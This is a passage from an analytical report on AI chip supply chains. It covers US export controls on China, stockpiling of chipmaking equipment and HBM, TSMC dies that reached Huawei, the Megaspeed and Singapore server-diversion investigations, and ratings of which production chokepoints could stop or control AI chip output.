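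The controls bar anyone in China from buying machines that are useful only for advanced chips. A much larger group of machines works for both old and new process generations, and a Chinese fab may buy these if it makes only older chips, so the seller has to know what the buyer will do with them. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC (China's leading contract chipmaker), Huawei and others had kept acquiring American equipment by deceiving exporters about who the buyer was. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that equipment makers were selling China nearly everything they offered, since most machines for 7-nanometer chips can plausibly be used for 28-nanometer ones. CSIS calls these claims provocative, but they describe a real weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars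 of exports.

China also bought large amounts of chipmaking equipment legally. ASML's sales there rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to €7 billion in 2023 and €10 billion in 2024, when China accounted for more than a third of the company's revenue. Chinese buyers spent about $50 billion on equipment from all suppliers in 2024, over 40 percent of the world total. Stockpiling explains only part of this. ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders that it could fill only once other customers postponed theirs, and many of the machines went to fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. But the increase was so large and so well timed that fear of further controls must have played some part.

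With these machines SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips without EUV, including AI chips for Huawei. It uses multipatterning, in which the fab splits a pattern too fine for one exposure across several photomasks and prints them one after another. If a layer takes four exposures instead of one, each lithography machine processes only about a quarter as many wafers for that layer, and every extra exposure adds a chance of misalignment. The method costs more and ruins more chips, but SMIC's 7-nanometer process appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, and a somewhat finer one followed in late 2025. CSIS reports that the 2024 rules target several kinds of equipment to make multipatterning harder, and that US officials expected this to matter most if allies did the same.

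A chipmaking machine bought before a ban can keep making chips for many years if it gets parts and service, whereas a stockpile of memory shrinks with every chip that uses it.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC said it had supplied nothing to Huawei since September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to find out how they were made, found a TSMC die inside an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI chip. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying a customer whose design matched the die. News reports identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in January 2025.

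Two months later, Gregory Allen of CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. TSMC has not confirmed the number. Huawei's next chip, the 910C, combines two such dies, so 2 million would be enough for a million 910Cs if none failed in packaging. Each 910C has about 80% of the rated performance of an Nvidia H100.

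The order would not have stood out to TSMC by its size. If a wafer yielded 60 usable dies, 2 million dies took about 33,000 wafers, or about 0.3 percent of the more than 12 million that TSMC ships a year. The design might have stood out, because a very large die built for AI is unusual and TSMC had the full layout.

TSMC's production records were presumably accurate about how many dies of this design the company had made and which customer had paid for them. An inspector who used those records to account for compute would have counted the dies correctly but attributed them to the wrong owner. The error was discovered only because an outside laboratory opened a finished product, and by then Huawei had the dies.

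The US government responded quickly by the standards of export control. Within weeks it told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 it required fabs to presume that an advanced die is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and it added reporting duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left some foreign designers with fewer ways to overcome that presumption. These rules apply only to future orders, so they could not retrieve the 2 million dies.

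### High-bandwidth memory

For two years the controls left out HBM, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips could still buy the memory to build their own, mostly from Samsung. The rules of December 2, 2024, closed this gap by limiting the data rate of exported stacks to 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. HBM2, which dates from 2016, is below the limit, and every later version exceeds it. Sellers may still supply HBM2, but only directly to the final user, who may not put it in AI chips.

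Chinese companies had been buying HBM ahead of the ban since early 2024, and they could keep buying after December 2 because the restriction became binding only on December 31. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December. Global HBM sales averaged $1.5 billion a month in 2024. At about $200 a stack, this was probably older memory, but Huawei's chips used older memory anyway.

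These shipments were legal, so they were not diversion, but they show how much a grace period can let through. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 7 million stacks would supply 875,000 chips, close to the million that TSMC's dies allowed. Both parts were scarce, but in the last months of 2024 Huawei turned out to have a large supply of the dies, and Chinese buyers secured nearly enough stacks to match.

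After that, the legal trade in HBM nearly ended, and China had to rely on its stockpiles and its own memory makers. CXMT, the leading one, was only beginning to produce HBM. The United States restricted the machines used to make HBM's vertical connections in order to slow CXMT down.

### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei does not publish its AI chip output, and estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside analysts expected about 800,000, made largely from the stored TSMC dies. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

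These figures matter for memory, because the fewer chips Huawei made in 2025, the more stacks it had left. Suppose that it started 2025 with 7 million stacks and that CXMT could supply 2 million more in 2026, as one outside estimate had it:

| | Low estimate for 2025 | High estimate for 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips made in 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Stacks left at the end of 2025 | 5.4 million | 0.6 million |
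| Stacks available in 2026, with CXMT's | 7.4 million | 2.6 million |
| Chips that this memory allows in 2026 | 925,000 | 325,000 |

On the low estimate, Huawei would have had enough memory to make 600,000 chips in 2026, and logic dies or the company's own plans would have limited output. On the high estimate, a memory shortage would have cut planned output almost in half. The calculation leaves out the stacks that Huawei bought before December 2024, which would raise its possible output, and the share of the 7 million that went to other Chinese chip designers, which would lower it.

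The high estimate seems more likely, since Huawei had the dies, the memory and plenty of customers, and little reason to leave finished parts in a warehouse. If so, memory was probably the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips by late 2026. A related-article headline in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) still described China's "AI chip crunch" as far from over, though a shortage of logic dies would also cause one. Huawei announced in 2025 that its 2026 chips would use HBM of its own design, but that helps only if a Chinese factory can make the memory in volume. Once the imported stacks run out, 2 million Chinese stacks a year would be enough for only 250,000 chips of the 910C type.

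### Megaspeed and the servers sent through Singapore

Finished chips pass through many more intermediaries before they reach their users. Nvidia sells to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. These companies sell to cloud companies and resellers, which may sell or rent to others. Megaspeed, a cloud company incorporated in Singapore, bought Nvidia hardware and rented out computing power from data centers in the region. US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in November 2026 that it complied with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

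The case became widely known that month, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for eleven days after reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang. By then, three governments had been investigating for more than a year. According to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

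Singapore began a separate inquiry in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), police and customs officers were investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations. Companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere the companies had not declared.

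Singapore learned of the US inquiry into Megaspeed only on June 24, 2025, when US officials came to inspect the company. By then the two countries' inquiries had been running in parallel for at least four months. Singapore's police then asked Super Micro for information and say the company cooperated only to a limited extent. They later asked the US government for help several times, but had received little as of November 2026. US officials have an interest in presenting their inquiry as effective, and Singaporean officials have an interest in explaining why theirs has taken so long, but their accounts don't contradict each other on the main dates.

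In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses relating to the declarations. They gave her a warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

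Malaysia's home minister said that police opened an investigation under the country's Strategic Trade Act in April 2025 (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026). They are examining whether Malaysia served as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that the trade ministry visited data centers used by Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, during regular monitoring. The ministry denied that these visits had cleared the company. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reports that Indonesian police, acting on an FBI request, searched the subsidiary and found empty server racks and no Nvidia chips. This finding doesn't establish whether any chips had arrived there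 or, if they had, where they went.

Two sums indicate the scale of Megaspeed's dealings in Nvidia chips, but neither measures diversion. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia said it had cut the company off, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. At perhaps $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 16,000 chips. *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (Kagi News, 2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, put the company's contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion, or some 270,000 chips at the same price. The contracted hardware may not all have been delivered, and the records did not show that it had reached China. According to the same summary, the US attorney general said prosecutors had found no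 evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang.

No US or Singaporean prosecutor had charged Megaspeed by mid-November. On November 23 the Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, so they now need a license for any American goods and will almost certainly not get one. The listing cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes, does not claim that any diversion took place. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data-center operator DayOne ended its dealings with Speedmatrix within two weeks of the listing.

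### The charges over 917 servers

In July 2026, prosecutors in Singapore charged four other companies, three firms of the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life, with false representation. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that, between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia executives buying servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus allegedly told the sellers that an Aperia company would be the end user. The inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off.

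In November prosecutors brought 41 charges against an executive of two further companies, which had purportedly acquired 917 servers from an Aperia firm in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that five people and six companies have been charged so far. Megaspeed is not one of the six, and no court has decided any of the charges. The authorities say only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips. If each server held eight chips, as AI servers commonly do, the 917 would contain about 7,300.

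Singapore's role in the trade also shows that the billing addresses in sales records can be a misleading guide to where AI chips are. Nvidia's accounts for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but a Singaporean minister told parliament that products delivered to the country made up less than 1 percent. Most of the difference has an innocent explanation, because large companies often handle their purchasing there.

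### The November 2026 rules and the halt in shipments

A US rule that took effect on November 19 controls advanced AI chips by both location and user. Exporters need a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

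The rule also covers renting. A Chinese company can use chips in a Malaysian data center over the internet, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is:

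**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips**

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training the model that made it famous on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so a rented cluster of that size would need a license. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable, so lawyers may argue for some time over whether a company that served Chinese customers in 2025 broke the law.

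A record of who holds each chip would not be enough to enforce this rule. A data center could declare every chip, show them all to an inspector and still violate the rule because of who its customers are.

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times. The report relied on three unnamed people, and it was unclear whether the halt would last or was a pause while the companies worked out how to comply. If the report is right, one chip designer interrupted supply to four countries within days, without damage to any factory, and lawful customers there lost their deliveries along with any unlawful ones.

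### Comparing the routes

China obtained machines, dies, memory and possibly finished chips in different ways, and only some of them broke any rule:

| | Sellers | Buyers | When others noticed | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines bought before or outside the limits | A few large firms in the US, Japan and the Netherlands | Many Chinese fabs | Within months, from sales figures | About $50 billion in 2024, mostly legal |
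| Logic dies | TSMC | Reportedly one, behind a front | After delivery, from a finished chip | Over 2 million dies |
| HBM | Mainly Samsung | A few Chinese companies | Before the ban, but sales were legal | About 7 million stacks in a month |
| Finished chips in servers | Several server makers and many resellers | Unknown | From monitoring in 2024 and a tip-off by early 2025 | 917 servers in the charges; arrival in China unproven |

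The largest known quantities of hardware came from the points in the supply chain with the fewest sellers. TSMC's dies could make a million AI chips, more than a hundred times as many as the 917 servers would hold. Because a sole seller handles such a large volume, one wrong judgment about a customer or a month's delay in a rule can let through more chips than years of trading in servers.

Having few sellers also made the loss easier to end. TSMC stopped supplying the suspected customer as soon as it knew, and Samsung stopped when the rule required it to. In the server trade, another $787 million of imports followed Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the United States eventually restricted whole countries. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because investigators know only of the cases they have found. Many small shipments could add up to a large number, and the Justice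 Department has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

The Commerce Department flagged Megaspeed through its monitoring in 2024, but Entity List action did not come until late 2026. The server charges in Singapore began with an anonymous tip, and the case of the TSMC dies began with a laboratory's findings. No seller in the latter two cases was the first to report a problem from its own records.

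### The case that the controls worked

China has fewer and worse AI chips than it would have in an open market. Its best domestic AI chips are made with older processes than Nvidia's and carry less memory, with 128 gigabytes on the 910C against 288 on Nvidia's B300. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. This is good evidence because he had no wish to make the policy look effective, though a founder may also find it convenient to blame a shortage.

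Chinese companies' purchases also suggest that domestic suppliers could not meet their needs. Huawei would hardly have relied on 2 million dies from TSMC if SMIC could have made enough good ones, and Chinese companies would hardly have bought 7 million stacks of memory in a month if a local supplier could have replaced them. Nvidia's figures are more ambiguous. China's share of its revenue fell from about 26 percent in the fiscal year before the controls to 13 percent three years later, but its sales there rose from about $7 billion to $17 billion because its total revenue had grown so much. Chinese buyers got more chips than before, mostly weaker ones, while American companies' purchases grew far faster.

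The controls would have had a larger effect with fewer gaps. If the HBM rule had taken effect the day it was published, and if TSMC had recognized the design, Huawei would have lacked the parts for most of the chips it was able to build in 2025.

### The case that they sped up China's own industry

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Chinese suppliers customers they could not have won otherwise. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to use Huawei's chips and software because Nvidia's were better. Sales of domestic chips have risen sharply since then. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, reported more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, although it started from a very low base. In 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 even though the US government was willing to allow its sale, which suggests that they had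 come to see dependence on Nvidia as the greater danger. CXMT's move into HBM and SMIC's finer processes also followed the restrictions.

But China wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 it adopted a target of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand at home by 2025, which it missed by a wide margin. The worldwide AI boom would also have raised sales of Chinese chips without the controls. The controls therefore caused only part of the growth, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how much.

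The acceleration has also been uneven. It is most plausible in memory and chip design, where Chinese companies were within a few years of their rivals and suddenly had the home market to themselves. The controls gave China a strong motive to develop its own lithography machines but did much less to help it build them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

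Both arguments can be right, since a policy can reduce the number of chips China has now and increase the number it makes in the 2030s. Their relative weight depends largely on when AI compute matters most. Someone who expects the next three or four years to be decisive would accept a stronger competitor later in exchange for a memory shortage in 2026. There is more reason to regret giving Huawei and CXMT a protected market if the contest will be long. On the evidence up to late 2026, the shortage is easier to demonstrate than the acceleration of Chinese production, and the leaks in 2024 weakened the controls more than any replacement parts Chinese factories had made.

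## Which nodes can stop AI chip production, and which can control it

The US export controls have probably reduced the number of AI chips Chinese companies can make. No accident or war described so far is known to have cut AI chip production much anywhere, although several removed at least a quarter of the world's supply of some input. The table lists accidents first, then long losses and shortages, then deliberate bans.

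| Case | Supply lost | Recovery time | Stock cover | Substitution time | Visible beforehand? | Effect on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, Japan, 2011 | About 25% of world supply | 4 months | 2–3 months | Partial, from other plants | Yes | None known |
| BT resin, Japan, 2011 | About 50% stopped, more disrupted | Over 2 months | 2–4 weeks | Ready for some packages | Yes | None known |
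| Naka earthquake damage, 2011 | 20% of car microcontrollers | Over 6 months | Unknown | Over 3 months for most | Not to carmakers | None known |
| Naka fire, 2021 | One building's output | 4 months | Under 5 days at Renesas | About 3 months | Yes | None known |
| Taiwan earthquakes, 1999, 2024, 2025 | Much of TSMC's output, briefly | 3–10 days | Unknown | Years | Yes | Small at most |
| ASML fire, Berlin, 2022 | Some EUV wafer-clamp production | Not published | Not published | No other EUV maker | Yes | None known |
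| Quartz, United States, 2024 | 70–90% of world supply | About 2 weeks | Longer than the stoppage | Untested | Yes | None known |
| Neon, Ukraine, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | No return at Mariupol | Weeks to months | Months | Partly | None known |
| Helium, Qatar, 2026 | About 30% of world supply | Over 9 months, incomplete | 1–6 months | 4–5 months | Yes | No large loss known |
| AI chip parts, since 2023 | None; demand outgrew supply | Still short after 3 years | Little or none | Several years | Partly | Limits output directly |
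| Japanese chemicals, 2019 | Up to 97% of one chemical's sales to South Korea | 8 weeks to its first license | 1–3 months | Months | Yes | None known |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 70% of the firm's shipments | 5 weeks to exemptions | About 3 weeks at Honda | Over 9 months | Partly | None known |
| US controls on China, since 2022 | EUV machines, best AI chips, nearly all HBM | No end date | Perhaps a year or more of HBM | Years, incomplete | Yes | Large, in China |

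### What the cases have in common

The share of supply lost is a poor guide to the damage. Most of the world's purest quartz was unavailable for two weeks in 2024, and wafer makers kept working. Nexperia's parts cost about two cents each, but Honda had to stop a car plant after three weeks without them. When only part of the supply fails, stocks last longer:

**Days until a shortage = stock cover ÷ share of supply lost**

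Akimitsu puts the largest memory maker's share of the HBM market at about 57 percent. Suppose its fabs stopped when packaging plants held 30 days of HBM, and buyers shared the remaining supply and kept using as much as before. The shortage would begin after 30 ÷ 0.57, or about 53 days. A ten-day stoppage, like TSMC's in 1999, would cause no shortage. A 100-day stoppage would lose (100 − 53) × 0.57, or about 27 days of world HBM production. The other two makers would have to more than double their output to fill the gap, and both had already sold everything they could make.

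Users replaced lost supplies of helium, neon and hydrogen fluoride within months because other companies already made the same substances. Microcontrollers, Nexperia's packaging and CoWoS took much longer to replace because customers had designed or certified their products around them. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study of natural disasters by Barrot and Sauvagnat, who similarly found that customers of a supplier hit by a disaster lost the most when its product was specific and hard to replace.

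Knowing about a dependence did little to reduce it. Only the Naka plant's failure in 2011 seems to have taken customers by surprise. Taiwan bought a growing share of its helium from Qatar while the trade statistics were public, and carmakers had few Renesas chips in stock ten years after the earthquake. Buyers prefer the cheapest good supplier until it fails, so today's concentration of suppliers will probably last unless governments pay to change it.

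### Accidents, long losses and bans

After an accident, everyone wants the plant to run again. Customers send workers, equipment makers move the plant up their delivery lists, and competitors have no reason to object for long. This is why repairs at Naka twice finished sooner than forecast. The effects of a long loss depend less on repairs than on whether other producers can expand and which buyers go without.

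A ban differs in three ways. First, the seller could resume supply tomorrow but does not want to, so a ban can last longer than any repair. Khan reports that the Dutch government refused in 2019, seven years ago, to renew ASML's license for EUV sales to China. Second, the target usually gets some warning, and Korean and Chinese buyers used theirs to stockpile. Third, the loss falls on the target alone. When Samsung stopped selling HBM to China, it had more to sell to everyone else, so few other companies had a reason to help China find a substitute.

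The accidents have one large gap as evidence about AI chips. None of them stopped an HBM or CoWoS plant for more than a few days, and most happened before AI chips were in short supply. The materials that did fail had many other users, and AI chipmakers could outbid them. If they can outbid everyone, they lose nothing until the remaining supply falls below their own needs:

**Largest loss that AI chips can absorb = 100% − AI chips' share of the input**

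| Input | Share that AI chips use | Loss they could absorb |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helium | Under 25% (all chipmaking) | Over 75% |
| Advanced logic wafers, 2025 | About 10% | About 90% |
| CoWoS, end of 2025 | At least 84% | At most 16% |
| HBM, end of 2025 | About 97% | About 3% |

The figures for logic, CoWoS and HBM come from Epoch AI's estimates for four US designers, and other AI chips use much of the remainder. The 90 percent figure for logic also overstates how much capacity AI chip designers could turn to in a disruption. A design made for TSMC's process can't move to Samsung's in a few weeks, and an earthquake or blockade could stop most of TSMC's advanced fabs at once. If several TSMC fabs were lost, AI chip designers could keep up production by outbidding phone companies for the remaining capacity, but they couldn't do this if all the fabs were lost. HBM and packaging have almost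 no other buyers to outbid, so even a partial loss would reduce the number of AI chips.

### Rating the nodes

An AI chip has to pass through every step of production, so a government that controls all of one step can cut off supply without help from other governments. If a step has several suppliers, they all have to refuse to sell, or buyers will go to one that still sells. Likewise, an accident stops production if it shuts down a whole step, but may not if it shuts down only one of several suppliers.

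The ratings below are judgments based on the cases. "Stop" rates how much AI chip production would suffer if the node failed, and "control" rates how well whoever holds the node could keep AI chips from particular users.

| Node | Does its loss stop AI chips, and how soon? | Can it be withheld from some users only? | Governments that must agree | Time to replace | Stop | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
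| New EUV machines | No, it only slows growth | Yes, by fab | Netherlands | Probably into the 2030s | Weak | Strong but slow |
| EUV servicing | Gradually, over months or years | Yes, by fab | Netherlands, and others for some parts | Years | Medium | Medium, untested |
| Leading-edge fabs | Yes, after about 10 weeks | Yes, by customer and design | Taiwan for most; South Korea, US, soon Japan | About 5 years | Strong | Strong |
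| HBM | Yes, after about 8 weeks plus stocks | Yes, by buyer, but buyers can store it | South Korea and US | Over 2 years | Strong | Medium to strong |
| Advanced packaging | Yes, within about 8 weeks | Yes, by customer and design | Taiwan for most; US and South Korea | Several years | Strong | Medium to strong |
| Substrate materials | Probably, after weeks or months | Hardly | Japan and Taiwan | 2 years or more | Strong, untested | Weak |
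| Gases and wafers | Only a near-total loss, after months | No | Many | Months | Weak | Weak |
| Chip designers | Partly, after orders already in production | Yes, by buyer | Mainly US | About 5 months to over a year | Medium | Medium |
| Finished servers | No | Yes, by buyer | Many | Weeks to months | Weak | Weak alone |

**EUV machines.** ASML sells them to a handful of companies and helps install them, so a machine is very hard to divert. Khan's list of chokepoints names the Netherlands as the only government needed to block them. It also recommends that the United States and Germany control the light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers inside them, so either country could probably halt ASML's production as well. But a fab that owns an EUV machine can use it to print phone chips or AI chips, and blocking sales of new machines doesn't limit the chips made on existing ones. This control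 is best suited to keeping a country from building advanced fabs.

Withdrawing service would have a faster effect, but no government has tried it on an EUV fab. Khan thought chipmaking machines might take years to fall into disrepair, whereas a fab that ran out of photoresist would soon have to stop. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, may lead to a test of withdrawing service from older machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their own rules.

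The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Dutch trade minister was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that relays Reuters and Bloomberg. If the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the EU. So a control that needs only one government's consent can still fail if that government decides it would lose too much by agreeing.

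**Leading-edge fabs** come closest to being able to both stop AI chip production and control it. TSMC holds the full layout of each chip and knows which customer ordered it, so it can refuse one design and make the next. But it can still be wrong about who the buyer is, as the dies that reached Huawei showed. Khan lists South Korea, Taiwan and the United States as the countries that must agree, and Japan will have to join them when TSMC's planned 3-nanometer fab there opens. No group of allies controls SMIC, which makes 7-nanometer AI chips in China.

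**HBM.** All three suppliers are based in South Korea or the United States, and in 2024 the United States restricted sales to China without waiting for a Korean law. A ban on HBM harms few buyers outside AI because nearly all of it goes into AI chips. But HBM stacks are standard parts that fit many chip designs and store well, so a buyer with a month's warning can stockpile them. A supplier that sells to a trading company also may not learn where its memory went. The rating for control would be lower if CXMT could already supply Chinese chip designers in volume.

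**Advanced packaging** joins logic to memory, so the packager knows what the finished chip will be. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market and could stop most AI chip production by closing its packaging plants. But Huawei apparently turned TSMC dies and Samsung memory into working chips without TSMC's packaging. A country that will accept lower volume and more waste can package AI chips itself, so packaging gives less control than TSMC's market share suggests.

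**Substrate materials.** A long stoppage at Nittobo, which makes glass cloth, might do as much harm as one at an HBM maker. But the cloth would be a poor means of control. Nittobo sells it to laminate makers, and the laminate goes through a substrate maker before it reaches the packager, so Nittobo has no practical way to refuse to supply a particular AI company.

**Gases and wafers.** Since 2011, supplies of wafers, neon, helium, hydrogen fluoride and (briefly) quartz have all been interrupted without stopping the leading chipmakers. A disruption in one input could still, in principle, halt production far downstream. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* concludes that it can, citing the OECD on the complexity of chipmaking, which can require more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals.

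**Chip designers.** A fire at Nvidia's offices would not damage any factories. If Nvidia stopped ordering, its rivals could use the free capacity for designs they already have, but their extra chips would take more than five months to arrive, because new wafers need about three months in the fab and ten weeks afterward. Nvidia supplies about 86 percent of AI chips by Akimitsu's figures, which makes its refusals to sell powerful. It reportedly halted shipments to four countries within days in November 2026. The United States has authority over most of the leading designers, though Khan adds Britain and Israel for some AI chips, and Huawei designs its own. Nvidia's control over a chip weakens quickly once it has sold the chip to a server maker.

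**Finished servers.** Server makers and resellers are closest to the final user, but there are many of them in many countries, so a buyer refused by one can try another. Their records are still needed to trace where chips end up.

### How earlier lists hold up

Khan's January 2021 list covers the inputs China needed to make advanced chips of any kind. Khan's first choice for export controls was lithography, and the cases support this. Khan expected the lack of EUV machines to hold Chinese fabs at 7 nanometers. Almost six years later, SMIC has a process only somewhat finer than that. Khan also thought China would need at least a decade to build a commercial EUV machine, and nothing so far contradicts this.

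Three other parts of the list look weaker:

- Khan included 300-millimeter wafers. The loss of a quarter of them in 2011 caused no serious shortage, though a joint refusal by Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea would be far harder to survive.
- For photoresist, Khan named Japan, the United States and South Korea as the smallest group that could impose a ban. Samsung had already bought its EUV photoresist from a Belgian plant in 2019. A ban would have to include Belgium or bind Japanese companies wherever they produce.
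- Khan rated the risk of diverting chipmaking machines as low because there was no precedent in China. Industry sources have since told CSIS that Chinese fabs obtained American machines by hiding who the buyer was.

Khan leaves out HBM, advanced packaging and substrates, although these have limited AI chip production more than anything else since 2023. This is probably because AI chips were a small business in 2021 and Khan was concerned with logic fabs.

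In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave chip design, EUV lithography, fabrication and cloud computing as examples of steps that a few companies dominate. They were right about fabs and EUV machines, but chip design has been easier to reproduce than its concentration suggested. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs at the time, yet Huawei designed a usable AI chip and lacked enough factories and memory to make it. The list does not single out HBM or packaging, though the packaging shortage had already begun.

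Akimitsu's index corrects the main omission by including both. But it also ranks gallium, at 9,804, above advanced packaging, at 8,100. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Gallium's price outside China rose sharply, but AI chip shortages since then have had other causes. A concentration index doesn't measure how long stocks last, how much of the input a chip needs, or how many other buyers would stop buying before chipmakers did.

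The consultancy Deloitte expected more chokepoints by 2026, including etching machines, design software, and the packaging of HBM with logic. Packaging has clearly become one. The United States restricted design software in 2025 but lifted the restrictions in July during a trade truce. They were too brief to test dependence on the software, since engineers could keep using the copies they had. Khan had warned that such copies could also be pirated.

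### AI chips without HBM

A control on HBM will miss good AI chips that don't use it, such as Nvidia's LP30. The LP30, based on technology licensed from the chip company Groq, stores data in about 500 megabytes of memory on the logic die. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the LP30 produced 3,431 tokens (pieces of words) a second from a model with 31 billion parameters, about four times as many as the next-fastest public service. The test ran one request at a time, which favors the LP30, but the chip was still clearly fast.

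Its weakness is capacity. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 576 times as much memory as one LP30. At one byte per parameter, the chips needed just to hold a model are:

**Chips needed = model size in gigabytes ÷ memory per chip in gigabytes**

| Task | Memory needed | LP30 chips | Rubin GPUs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run a model with 31 billion parameters | 31 GB | 62 | 1 |
| Run a model with 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 2,000 | 4 |
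| Train a model with 31 billion parameters | About 500 GB | About 1,000 | 2 |

The last row assumes 16 bytes per parameter, which is typical when a developer has to store training information as well as the model. Real systems need more chips of both kinds to run faster and to hold working data. Nvidia sells the LP30 as an addition to Rubin GPUs, which process the user's input while the LP30s help generate the answer (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Google's newest chip for running models, the TPU 8i, also has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to a survey on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

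Another way around HBM is to use large amounts of ordinary memory. *Majestic Labs ditches the GPU to beat Nvidia’s memory wall* (Dina, 2026) describes a startup's server with up to 128 terabytes of LPDDR6, a type of memory developed for phones and laptops. About 440 Rubin GPUs hold the same amount. Ordinary memory is much slower than HBM, and the startup still has to prove that customers can run large models on its server at a competitive speed. If it succeeds, a ban on HBM would be much less effective, because phone memory is far too common to restrict.

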